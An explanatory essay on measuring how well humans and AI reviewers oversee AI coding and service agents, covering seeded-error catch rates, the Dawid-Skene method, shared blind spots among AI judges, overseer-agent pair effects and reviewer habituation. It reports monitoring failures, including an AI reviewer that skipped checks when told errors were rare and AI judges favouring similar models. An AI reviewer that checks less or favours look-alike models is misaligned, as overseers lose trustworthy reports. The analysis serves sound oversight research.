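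No number of approvals is enough if s is zero. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic gate passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The gate missed defects mostly because it didn't use the AI judge's notes. In a later count, the judge had noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. An engineer's approvals could mislead in the same way. If rejecting a change means restarting the whole task, the engineer may approve it and fix the mistake by hand, and the log will show no error.

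### Seeded errors

To correct the log, the company has to know s, the reviewer's catch rate. The most direct way to measure it is to seed errors and count how many the reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches 27 of 30 seeded errors, the measured rate is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 74% to 97%. If a reviewer catches only 4, the rate is 13%, with an interval from about 5% to 30%.

For the log with 2% rejections, and still taking f as 0.5%, the agent's error rate is between 1.6% and 2.0% using the first interval, which is precise enough for most decisions. Using the second, it is between 5% and 31%. Thirty seeded errors are therefore enough to identify a weak reviewer, but not to work out how good that reviewer's agent is. Even with the strong reviewer, the share of actions that are uncaught errors could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.5%.

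Lee and colleagues give a formula for the combined uncertainty. In the notation used here, with n actions in the log, m₁ seeded errors and m₂ actions known to be correct, the variance of the estimated error rate is approximately

[ r(1 − r)/n + p²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/m₂ ] / (s − f)²

With 1,000 logged actions, 30 seeded errors and 400 known correct actions, the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points for the strong reviewer and 6.9 for the weak one. More seeded errors would hardly reduce the standard error for the strong reviewer, because p² is tiny and most of the uncertainty comes from the log and the false alarm rate. The seeded errors contribute most of the uncertainty for the weak reviewer, and dividing by the small difference between s and f magnifies the uncertainty from every source.

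This arithmetic doesn't help if seeded errors are easier to catch than real ones. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems on scientific papers with injected errors, and detection generally rose as the errors became more blatant. A company could therefore get almost any catch rate it wanted by choosing how obvious to make the errors. Small giveaways can also affect the rate. Lijo had an AI reviewer check financial briefs seeded with wrong figures. It caught 89% of the figures copied from another company in the same brief, which left a visible duplicate, compared with 44–67% of the other kinds.

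Seeded errors can also miss a whole category of fault. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and ran the papers through a range of AI systems. Together the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports a similar gap in an automatic grader of medical agents. The grader detected 91% of injected faults but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. The same fault also occurred, unseeded, in 9 of the 587 ordinary runs that the grader had accepted. For the billing code, the company would need to seed missing steps, such as a refund check that the agent never wrote, as well as wrong lines.

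Reviewers may also check less carefully when they expect fewer errors. Lijo told an AI reviewer that 3% of drafts contained an error when the true figure was 30%. The reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. When it knew the true rate, it checked every draft and no wrong figures got through. Telling it to treat the 3% figure as unverified made little difference. The experiment covered one AI model that had the costs of checking in its instructions, so it is only indirect evidence about people. But it suggests that a good record could reinforce itself, because reviewers who hear that an agent is reliable may check less, catch fewer errors and so produce an even better record.

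### A second review and the Dawid–Skene method

Instead of inventing errors, the company can have a second engineer review the same actions without seeing the first engineer's verdicts, then investigate every action that either engineer rejected. Similarly, Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* notes that medical researchers usually confirm a diagnosis only for people with at least one positive test. If the two engineers miss errors independently, the errors that one finds are a fair sample for testing the other. The first engineer's catch rate is then the share of the second's confirmed errors that the first also found.

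Zhang and colleagues had two people label 80 conversations independently. One flagged 15 as defective, the other flagged 9, and 8 were on both lists. If all the flags were right, the first person caught 8 of the second's 9, a catch rate of 89%, and the second caught 8 of the first's 15, or 53%. The estimated total is about 17 defective conversations (15 × 9 / 8), and at least one person flagged 16. Zhang and colleagues confirmed real defects in 7 of the 8 conversations that only one person flagged, so even a careful reader of whole transcripts can have a modest catch rate.

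Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, went further and estimated each observer's error rates with no confirmed answers at all. Their application was patient records. Applied to an agent, the method starts with a guess about which actions are wrong, such as the majority verdict, and then repeats two steps:

1. Use the current guess to calculate p and each reviewer's s and f.
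2. Use those rates to calculate the probability that each action is wrong, given who rejected it.

The calculation ends when the numbers stop changing. Suppose that at some point p is 10%, reviewer A catches 80% of errors, B and C each catch 50%, and all three have false alarm rates of 5%. If only A rejects an action, the weight for the action being wrong is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.020, and the weight for it being correct is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.041. The probability that the action is wrong is therefore 33%. In the next round, it counts as a third of an error, which A caught and B and C missed. If A and B both reject the action, the probability rises to 90%.

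The method needs at least three reviewers unless the company has some answers from elsewhere. Two reviewers can produce four combinations of verdicts. Because the shares of those combinations add up to one, they provide only three independent numbers for five unknowns (p and two rates for each reviewer). Three reviewers provide seven independent numbers for seven unknowns. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses only two AI classifiers but supplements them with 400 human labels. The company must also assume that reviewers do better than chance, because swapping the labels "wrong" and "correct" fits the verdicts equally well. If only 2% of actions are wrong, three engineers would have to review the same 1,000 actions for the sample to include about 20 errors.

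Both approaches fail when reviewers share a blind spot. Suppose no engineer at the company ever spots 40% of the agent's errors, and each catches 90% of the rest. Their real catch rate is 54%, but comparing their verdicts suggests 90%, because they never disagree about an error they all approve. With 2% of actions rejected, the company would estimate that uncaught errors make up 0.17% of actions, when the real figure is about 1.3%. Such blind spots are plausible among programmers. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Ghanem attributes this to people with similar training making similar mistakes in the same hard places.

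AI reviewers also tend to make the same errors as one another. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models whether one sentence followed from another. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The Dawid–Skene method, which weights votes by each voter's estimated reliability, got 70.7% of the answers right, slightly less than the 72.0% from a simple majority vote. Choosing models from different companies may not solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that three leading models from different providers all made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Kohli estimates that human panels provide about twice as much independent information as AI panels, though that calculation treats the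 human annotators as interchangeable.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a model extension called GLAD, which can allow for some errors being harder to spot than others by giving each item its own difficulty. But the reviewers' verdicts still can't reveal an error that all of them approve. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes. The company could pick 50 approved changes at random and have someone work out from the billing rules what each should have done.

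### Indicators of real review

Ghanem proposes measuring shared blind spots with the *coincident-failure ratio*, which is the reviewer's miss rate on the agent's own errors divided by the reviewer's miss rate on independently seeded errors. A reviewer who misses 10% of seeded errors and 30% of the agent's has a ratio of 3. A ratio of 1 means the reviewer misses both kinds of error at the same rate. The comparison is fair only if the seeded errors are about as hard to spot as the agent's, and finding the agent's own errors requires a thorough audit.

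Ghanem also lists conditions for effective human review, each with an indicator that a company can record.

| Condition | Indicator |
|---|---|
| Competence | Catch rate on seeded faults without AI help |
| Time | Median review time compared with the time available; length of the queue |
| Information | Decision records with missing fields |
| Judgement before the machine's verdict | How often reviewers record their own view first, and how often it differs from the machine's |
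| Vigilance | Catch rate on seeded faults over time; override rate compared with the machine's measured error rate |
| Organisational independence | Reporting lines; register of conflicts of interest |
| Authority to halt | Time to halt in exercises; log of drills |

The override rate is useful because the company already has it. Ghanem argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing it. The approval formula turns this observation into an estimate:

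s = [ r − (1 − p)f ] / p

If an independent audit finds that 5% of the agent's actions are wrong, and a reviewer with a false alarm rate of 0.5% rejects 1% of all the agent's actions, the reviewer's catch rate is about 10%. Ghanem reports no new experiment and sets no pass marks, so the list is a sensible starting point rather than a tested standard. Ghanem also recommends changing the set of test faults regularly and keeping it secret, so nobody can learn to pass the test.

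### The paradox of weak reviewers

Once the company knows p and s, it can ask whether review is worth the cost. Let H be the harm from an uncaught error and c the cost of one review. A review prevents an average harm of psH, so it seems worth having when

psH > c

Suppose 2% of the agent's actions are wrong, an error costs $1,000 and a review costs $5. Suppose also that the senior engineer catches 90% of errors and the newcomer catches 13.6%. The senior engineer's reviews prevent $18 of harm per action, so the company keeps them. The newcomer's prevent only $2.72, so the company drops them and lets the agent act unsupervised when it works for the newcomer. The company would keep the senior engineer's reviews until the agent's error rate fell below about 0.6%, but would drop the newcomer's once it fell below about 3.7%.

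With a false alarm rate of 0.5%, the approval log would show that the senior engineer rejects 2.3% of this agent's actions and the newcomer rejects 0.8%. A manager who granted autonomy to any agent with fewer than 1% of its actions rejected would therefore also choose the newcomer's agent.

Lijo's model of checking has the same consequence. In it, checking isn't worthwhile when the error rate is below κ/(C − R), where κ is the average time needed to find an error when there is one, C is the later loss if it is missed, and R is the time needed to repair it straight away, all in minutes. With κ = 5, C = 600 and R = 10, the threshold is 0.85%. A reviewer who needs 50 minutes instead of 5 should stop checking at any error rate below about 8.5%, although the agent's errors do just as much harm.

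The calculation is correct, but it only determines whether this person's review is worth $5. To decide whether the agent should act, the company has to compare the total expected cost of each option.

| Option | Harm from uncaught errors | Cost of review | Total per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who catches 90% | $2.00 | $5.00 | $7.00 |
| Reviewer who catches 13.6% | $17.28 | $5.00 | $22.28 |
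| No review | $20.00 | $0 | $20.00 |
| Withhold the action | $0 | $0 | The value of the action |

Dropping the weak review saves $2.28 per action, while switching to the better reviewer saves $15.28. The better reviewer could charge up to $18 per action and still cost less than no review. If the action is worth $12 to the company, it is worth taking only with the better reviewer. If it is worth $30, the company would come out ahead on average even without review, but it would gain another $13 by using the better reviewer.

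These figures leave out the cost of wrongly rejecting good work, which adds about 25 cents per action if the false alarm rate is 0.5% and each mistaken rejection costs $50. They also count every error as equally harmful, although charging every customer twice does far more harm than a typo in a help page. The company should therefore do the calculation separately for each class of action.

The company can let the agent write and test the billing changes overnight but have it wait to merge them until a qualified reviewer is available in the morning. This is an alternative to leaving the agent unsupervised or having the newcomer approve every step. If no qualified reviewer is available and the expected harm from merging a change exceeds its value, the agent shouldn't merge it at all.

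## Whether each pair needs a record of its own

A company that tests its engineers with seeded errors can give each engineer a catch rate, and it can score each agent by how often reviewers catch its errors. If the two scores together predict how well a particular engineer will oversee a particular agent, the company doesn't need to test them together, and any engineer with a high enough score can take over an agent's overnight runs. If the prediction is often wrong, the company needs a record for each pair and should grant permission pair by pair.

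### The pair effect

The usual way to model this uses odds instead of percentages. A catch rate of 80% means odds of 4, because the reviewer catches four errors for each one missed. For overseer i and agent j, the natural logarithm of the odds is

ln[ sᵢⱼ / (1 − sᵢⱼ) ] = μ + oᵢ + aⱼ + gᵢⱼ

Here μ is the average over all pairs. The overseer term, oᵢ, is positive for someone who catches more errors than average, whichever agent made them. The agent term, aⱼ, is positive if an agent's errors are easier than average to catch. This is separate from the agent's error rate, since an agent can make a few well-hidden mistakes or many obvious ones. The *pair effect*, gᵢⱼ, is how much better or worse this overseer does with this agent than the other terms predict. Adding terms on the log scale multiplies the odds, so the predicted catch rate always stays between 0% and 100%.

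These invented catch rates show three overseers with two agents, first without pair effects and then with them.

| Overseer | Agent A, without | Agent B, without | Agent A, with | Agent B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior engineer | 80% | 60% | 65% | 75% |
| Experienced colleague | 60% | 36% | 75% | 21% |
| Newcomer | 40% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Average | 60% | 39% | 60% | 39% |

Without pair effects, every overseer's odds of catching an error are about 2.7 times as high with agent A as with agent B. If the company has tested the senior engineer with both agents and the colleague only with A, it can calculate that the colleague will catch 36% of B's errors. With pair effects, the same calculation predicts 83%, but the colleague catches only 21%. Each overseer's average and each agent's average are the same in both halves of the table, so a company that kept only the averages couldn't tell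 whether there were pair effects.

Education researchers face a similar problem when several people mark several pupils' essays. Their method, *generalizability theory*, goes back to a 1963 article by Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser, which Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, identify as the first on the subject. Brennan (2025), in *Generalizability Theory*, writes the score that rater r gives person p on task t as

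X = μ + vₚ + vₜ + vᵣ + vₚₜ + vₚᵣ + vₜᵣ + vₚₜᵣ

For oversight, the agent replaces the person, the overseer replaces the rater and the class of action replaces the task. The term vₚᵣ is then the pair effect, and the last term also includes everything due to chance. The analysis estimates how much each term varies. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, explains that raters who differ only in severity give consistently higher or lower scores, while an interaction means that they also rank the same pieces of work differently. A company can correct for severity with one number per overseer, but that number can't correct for different rankings.

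### The cost of testing every pair

Ten agents and thirty overseers make 300 pairs. At 200 seeded errors per pair, the company would need 60,000 seeded errors, or 2,000 for each overseer. If one change in twenty contained a seeded error, each overseer would have to review 40,000 changes. At five minutes each, that is about two years of full-time work. Replacing one agent would create thirty new pairs and require another 6,000 seeded errors. Even with 200 seeded errors per pair, if an overseer's true catch rate with an agent was 60%, the 95% margin of error would be about 7 percentage points either way.

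Scoring agents and overseers separately takes a tenth as many seeded errors as scoring each pair. Each of the 30 overseers reviews 200 seeded errors, spread evenly over the ten agents, for a total of 6,000. Each agent's score is then based on 600 seeded errors, but each pair has only 20.

Twenty results are too few to judge a pair alone, but the company can combine them with the prediction from the two separate scores. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*:

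estimate = predicted + w × (observed − predicted)

w = τ² / [ τ² + s(1 − s)/n ]

Here, s is the predicted catch rate, n is the number of seeded errors the pair has reviewed, and τ is the standard deviation of pair effects, measured on the catch rate itself for simplicity. The weight w is close to zero when the pair has few results and approaches one as results accumulate.

Suppose the two scores predict a catch rate of 0.60, the pair achieves 0.80, and τ is 0.05. With 20 seeded errors, w is 0.17 and the estimate rises only to about 0.63. The rise is small because luck is the more likely explanation. An overseer with a true catch rate of 0.60 would catch 16 or more of the 20 errors about one time in 20, while a pair effect of 0.20 would be four standard deviations from the average, which is far rarer. With 200 seeded errors, w is 0.68 and the estimate is about 0.74. If τ were 0.15, 20 seeded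 errors would be enough to raise the estimate to 0.73.

The company therefore needs to estimate τ, which it can do from the 6,000 results of the cheap test before deciding whether it needs the expensive one. With 20 seeded errors per pair and catch rates around 60%, chance alone would scatter the pairs' results around their predictions with a standard deviation of about 11 points. If the observed standard deviation is 12 points, τ is about 5 points (√(12² − 11²)), with a 95% interval from roughly zero to 7. If it is nearly 19 points, τ is about 15.

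Even if pair effects exist, they matter only for pairs whose predicted catch rate is near the pass mark. If the company requires a catch rate of 75% and τ is 5 points, a pair with a predicted rate of 90% is safe unless its pair effect is three standard deviations below average, but a pair with a predicted rate of 77% needs its own test. The company could use its seeded errors on the few dozen pairs that close to the mark.

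### What researchers have measured

No published study appears to have measured pair effects among people who oversee AI agents. To do so, researchers would have to assign each overseer several agents and count the errors that overseer caught with each one.

The closest estimate comes from medical training. Senior doctors in Taiwan record how much supervision a trainee needs on a particular case, using a five-level scale from only observing to supervising junior colleagues. *Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) analysed 45,526 ratings that 448 supervisors gave to 466 ear, nose and throat trainees. Differences between trainees accounted for 26.9% of the variance, differences between supervisors for 10.8%, and the particular pairing of trainee and supervisor for 10.4%. Another 40.1% was unexplained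 variation from one case to the next, and the rest came from tasks and settings.

The pair effect was therefore about as large as the difference between strict and lenient supervisors, with a standard deviation of about a third of a level. Still, separate scores for trainee and supervisor would explain 78% of the lasting differences between pairs (37.7 of 48.1 percentage points). If overseers and AI agents behaved like supervisors and trainees, a score for each would be a good but imperfect guide to the pair.

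The 10.4% may be too high because the supervisors didn't rate the same cases and the main model didn't account for a trainee's year of training. If one supervisor worked with a trainee in the first year and another did in the fourth, they would appear to disagree even if both were right. The ratings are also opinions about how much supervision a trainee needs, not measures of how well supervisors catch the trainee's mistakes.

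In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) come closest to the right way to model people working with AI. They analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two language models. Their appendix describes how to split joint performance into the user's ability, the model's capability and the compatibility of the two, just as the equation for catch rates does. But Riedl and Weidmann couldn't estimate compatibility, because each person worked with only one model.

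They did look for two patterns that could produce pair effects. They found no difference in how much the stronger model helped more and less able people. They also did not find that some people gained mostly on hard questions and others on easy ones, although their test could have missed a small effect of this kind. These results make large pair effects a little less likely, at least in answering exam questions.

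In the same study, people's ability alone and their ability with AI were only moderately correlated, at 0.34, or 0.64 among those who answered more questions alone. The models' own scores were an even worse guide to how well people did with them. One model answered 71% of the questions correctly and the other 39%, but with people's help the 32-point gap shrank to about six. A company should therefore score overseers while they review agents' work, and score each agent by how well people catch its errors. A coding test for the engineer and a benchmark for the agent can't replace these scores.

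Radiologists sometimes work with more than one AI. In *Elbow trauma in children*, eight radiologists read X-rays with and without each of two models. The first model raised their average sensitivity from 0.82 to 0.88, while the second lowered their average specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, from 0.86 to 0.83. The choice of model mattered, but averages can't show whether some radiologists did better with the second model than with the first. Publishing results for each reader would help, but this seems rare. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* pooled studies in which the same readers worked with and without AI, and none of those studies reported results by individual reader and case, which a proper analysis would need.

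Public code repositories contain far more data. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, examined 2,807 popular repositories that had received proposed changes from at least one of five coding agents, but only 8.3% had received changes from two or more. Even after adjusting for the agent and the change, differences between repositories accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long the agents' changes took to be merged or closed, so the receiving side clearly matters. But because so few repositories used several agents, it is hard to separate a repository's general habits from its experience with one agent. A repository can also have many reviewers, so it is not equivalent to a single overseer.

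*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports that repositories accepted 37% of agents' proposed performance fixes if the agent was new to them and 70% if they had already merged at least 20 of its changes. This gap isn't clear evidence of a strong pair effect, because maintainers who like an agent's work keep using it and those who don't stop, so the repositories with long records are a selected group. Some maintainers also accept more from agents in general. Repositories that had merged over 90% of earlier changes from any agent accepted 84% of the fixes, compared with 33% for those that had merged 40% or less. Maintainers may also accept fixes that are incorrect.

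### Matches that a rule can capture

Even a large pair effect in a company's records might not justify giving the permission to a named pair. Suppose the senior engineer catches 80% of billing errors and 40% of timetable errors, while a colleague catches 40% of billing errors and 80% of timetable errors. Agent A makes 90% of its errors in billing code and the rest in timetable code, and agent B does the reverse. The senior engineer will then catch 76% of A's errors and 44% of B's, while the colleague will catch 44% of A's and 76% of B's. The company's records would show a large pair effect, although neither engineer has any special relationship with either agent. If the company recorded catch rates separately for billing and timetables, the effect would disappear. The company could then require a billing test for anyone who oversees billing changes, and a new engineer who passed could start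 without a record with agent A.

Computer scientists have studied this kind of matching under the name *learning to defer*, in which an algorithm decides whether a model should answer a case or pass it to an expert. When there are several experts, the algorithm must also choose among them, and their accuracy and cost can both vary from case to case (*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, 2025). *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested an algorithm on images labelled by people, using three groups of labels to represent three experts. The algorithm learned to send images to more suitable experts, who were substantially more accurate than experts chosen at random.

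This research also confirms that choosing among many experts takes a lot of data. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) showed that training with several experts can make the model's own predictions worse, because the algorithm has to learn whom to trust as well as how to answer. Asking every expert about every training case is also expensive, so *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) proposes querying only some of them. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) cites work by Tailor and colleagues on adapting to experts the system has never seen before, which a company needs when it hires someone. These methods mostly match experts to cases for one model, so they support qualifying overseers by type of work but don't show whether the same expert would do equally well with a different agent.

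An overseer's general leaning towards approval can also look like a pair effect. Suppose a strict reviewer catches 90% of errors but rejects 10% of correct changes, while a lenient one catches 40% and rejects 1%. If an agent is wrong 2% of the time, the lenient reviewer gives the wrong verdict on 2.2% of its changes and the strict one on 10%. If an agent is wrong 30% of the time, the lenient reviewer's figure rises to 18.7% and the strict one's stays at 10%. Each reviewer appears to suit a different agent, but the company can calculate these figures from s, f and p without a separate record for each pair.

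Such differences between people can be large. Riedl and Weidmann also analysed an experiment in which 1,621 people either worked alone or received an AI's advice without being able to discuss it. Those who received advice varied in how readily they deferred to the AI, in some tasks nearly as much as they varied in judgement. A company that records only the share of correct verdicts could not distinguish differences in deference from differences in judgement.

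AI reviewers tend to favor models similar to themselves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) had nine models judge the answers of 39 models. The judges gave higher scores to models that tended to make the same mistakes as they did, even after adjusting for the accuracy of the model being judged. One judge from the Qwen family accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

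Their similarity measure builds on an earlier one that compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they actually do so on 91%, k is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for which wrong answer each model gives and the probability it assigns to each option. A company can calculate it by having each model answer the same questions once, before any of them reviews another's work. The company could then ban pairs whose similarity exceeds a set limit, without keeping a record of reviews for each pair.

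Personality is a less certain case. In *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly paired 1,258 people with AI agents instructed to show high or low levels of five personality traits. Each pair designed advertisements together. The largest effect was in pairs of an extraverted person and a conscientious AI, whose advertisements raters scored 0.39 standard deviations lower. Because the pairing was random, people's preferences for particular agents can't explain the result. In the three worst combinations, the AI challenged its partner slightly less and followed directions slightly more, which would be worrying if it also happened in oversight.

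These effects come from combinations of traits, so a company could in principle apply them to a new employee after a short questionnaire. But choosing overseers this way would be premature, because Ju and Aral say the good and bad pairings were not fully predictable in advance, and designing an advertisement for 40 minutes is very different from checking billing code.

A company can test whether an apparent pair effect is really a match of this kind by replacing the overseer with someone who has similar scores on the same type of work. If the replacement catches about as many of the agent's errors, the company can write the required scores into its rule instead of naming the overseer. If the replacement does much worse, the original overseer may know something about this agent that the tests don't measure, perhaps from months of working with it.

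## What changes when one overseer works with one agent for a long time

After a year with the same coding agent, the senior engineer may oversee it better or worse than at the start. The engineer has learned where this agent tends to go wrong and can check those places first. But after approving thousands of correct changes, the engineer may also have stopped checking. Reviews get faster either way, so the company can't tell from their speed which has happened.

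It helps to split the catch rate into two parts. Let v be the share of the agent's errors that lie in the work the overseer actually examines, and k the share of those errors that the overseer recognises. Then

s = v × k

Suppose the engineer examines every change in the first month and recognises half of the errors, for a catch rate of 50%. A year later, the engineer examines only a third of the changes but recognises 80% of the errors in them. If the engineer has learned to pick the third that contains 90% of the errors, the catch rate rises to 72%. If the engineer picks at random, it falls to about 27%.

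### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has the largest body of data on experienced users. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking permission, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

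Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users still oversee the agent but move from approving its actions to monitoring them. On this reading, a new user approves each action beforehand and so has little reason to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong, and may have a better sense of when that is necessary.

The data don't show whether the interruptions caught errors. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. The most common reason, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they had all the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. Perhaps a third of interruptions could have been responses to a mistake, and nobody counted the mistakes that users missed.

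Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people discovering the setting.

The more careful users may also have stayed longer. The study included only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Most people don't use a coding agent that much, and those who do may have been different from the start. Suppose careful users interrupt 10% of turns and everyone else interrupts 4%. If careful users made up one-sixth of beginners and five-sixths of those who stayed, the average would rise from 5% to 9% without anyone changing their habits. A shift that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the rise.

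Even if Anthropic's interpretation is correct, it applies only while someone is watching, and nobody watches an overnight run. The usage data are therefore a much weaker reason to let experienced users leave the agent alone overnight than to let them approve fewer steps during the day.

### Reviewers and radiologists over time

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of AI-written changes to public code repositories over about seven months of 2025. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so. Approval of human-written changes in the same repositories fell over the same months,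 so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

The researchers think habituation is the most likely explanation, because the people whose approvals rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. They argue that someone with good reason to trust the agent more would approve more but inspect as closely as before. This argument is weaker than it looks, because reviewers use comments to report faults. If the agents' code improved, an equally careful reviewer would also comment less and approve more. The agents received updates during 2025, and the study did not measure code quality. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which is some evidence that improving code isn't the whole explanation. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate.

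Some people in this study reviewed several agents, and their approval rates rose by similar amounts for three of those agents, between 8.7 and 9.8 percentage points. Yu, Jia and colleagues warn that too few people did this to support a firm conclusion. If the pattern holds, though, reviewers become more trusting of agents in general, and a company couldn't restore a reviewer's caution by switching to another agent.

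*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers a longer period, in a hospital system where an AI flags scans that seem to show a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, and a radiologist makes the diagnosis. Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed only 2–3% of the time throughout. The paper leaves open whether radiologists learned that the flags were usually right, came to defer to the AI, or worried about liability if they rejected a flag and the patient did have a clot.

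When patients had another scan within 30 days of a radiologist rejecting a flag, the radiologist and the AI both found a clot on 31% of the second scans, and neither found one on 65%. Some of the rejections may have been mistakes, in which case fewer rejections would be an improvement. But few patients had a second scan, they weren't a random sample, and a clot can form between scans. Patient mortality and the share of all scans diagnosed with a clot both hardly changed after the AI was introduced.

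Radiologists still differed widely in the fifth year. Those near the top of the range rejected about half of the AI's flags, while the median radiologist rejected almost none. However, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recalculated this range every year, so it doesn't show whether the same radiologists stayed sceptical. Chance also contributes to the spread. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month and the AI flagged about 11% of them, or about seven a year. A radiologist who rejects 12% of flags in the long run would reject none out of seven in about 41% of years, and two or more in about 20%. The radiologists also changed over time. They were active in the data for only 1.7 years on average, so the group that rejected 12% of flags included different people from the group that had rejected 30%.

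The rejection rate is also a poor indicator of whether a particular radiologist is still looking at the image behind the AI's flag. Radiologists who rarely looked at it agreed with about 81% of flags, as did those who looked most often. Those in between agreed with up to 91%. The researchers suggest that radiologists who rarely looked were bypassing the AI, while those who looked most often examined its evidence and found reasons to disagree.

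A company could separate learning from inattention by planting two kinds of error in the agent's work each month, those it often makes and those it rarely makes. An engineer who is learning the agent's habits should catch a larger share of the common errors over time, and one who is also looking at less of the work should catch a smaller share of the rare ones. None of these studies measured a catch rate over time, and studies of people supervising coding agents are often much shorter. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), for example, observed developers in sessions designed to fit into 40 minutes, and recommends following them for longer.

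### Shortcuts and lost skills

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one company, and shows both effects in the same people. One developer described a "sense of familiarity" with what the agent gets wrong and what it nearly always gets right. This knowledge helps mostly before the agent starts, when the developer decides how to divide up a task and how much detail to provide. Once the agent was running, the developers rarely monitored it, and most never deliberately looked at its reasoning. That doesn't fit well with Anthropic's account of experienced users as active monitors. The researchers suspect that the developers saw little need to watch because they gave the agents small tasks. The finding may not apply to a longer, overnight list of tasks, or to current agents, which are more capable than those in use when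 the interviews took place in the summer of 2025.

Developers took four shortcuts when they reviewed finished work. They assumed the agent had followed its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the output, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know well. One had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. The researchers regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the volume of work agents produce. But in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the supplied tests missed every silent defect. And people who defer to the agent on unfamiliar subjects do the least checking on the work they are least able to judge.

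Developers also said they knew the code less well because they hadn't written it. One who wanted to change a font size spent a good while working out how the code worked. In the survey behind *Hedwig* (2026), the paper on the tool that learns a developer's guidelines, 12 of 21 experienced users were concerned about losing their understanding of the codebase.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) generalize this concern in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from the "irony of automation", which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice but must still step in when something unusual and difficult happens. Overseeing an agent takes knowledge of the work, awareness of what the agent is doing and the habit of questioning it. People develop all three by doing the work they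 now hand to the agent.

Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but not that these would solve the problem, because judging an explanation takes the same critical skills that they expect will decline.

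Their position paper reports no new experiment. Its evidence for skill loss comes mainly from other kinds of automation and from tasks such as writing essays with a language model, so a company can't use it to predict how quickly a senior engineer would lose the ability to spot billing errors. The paper also isn't fully independent of the interviews, which it cites and which Passi helped conduct. But the mechanism is plausible, and some of the remedies require few resources. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI, and that organisations plant known errors and give overseers who miss them a break, a change of duties or retraining.

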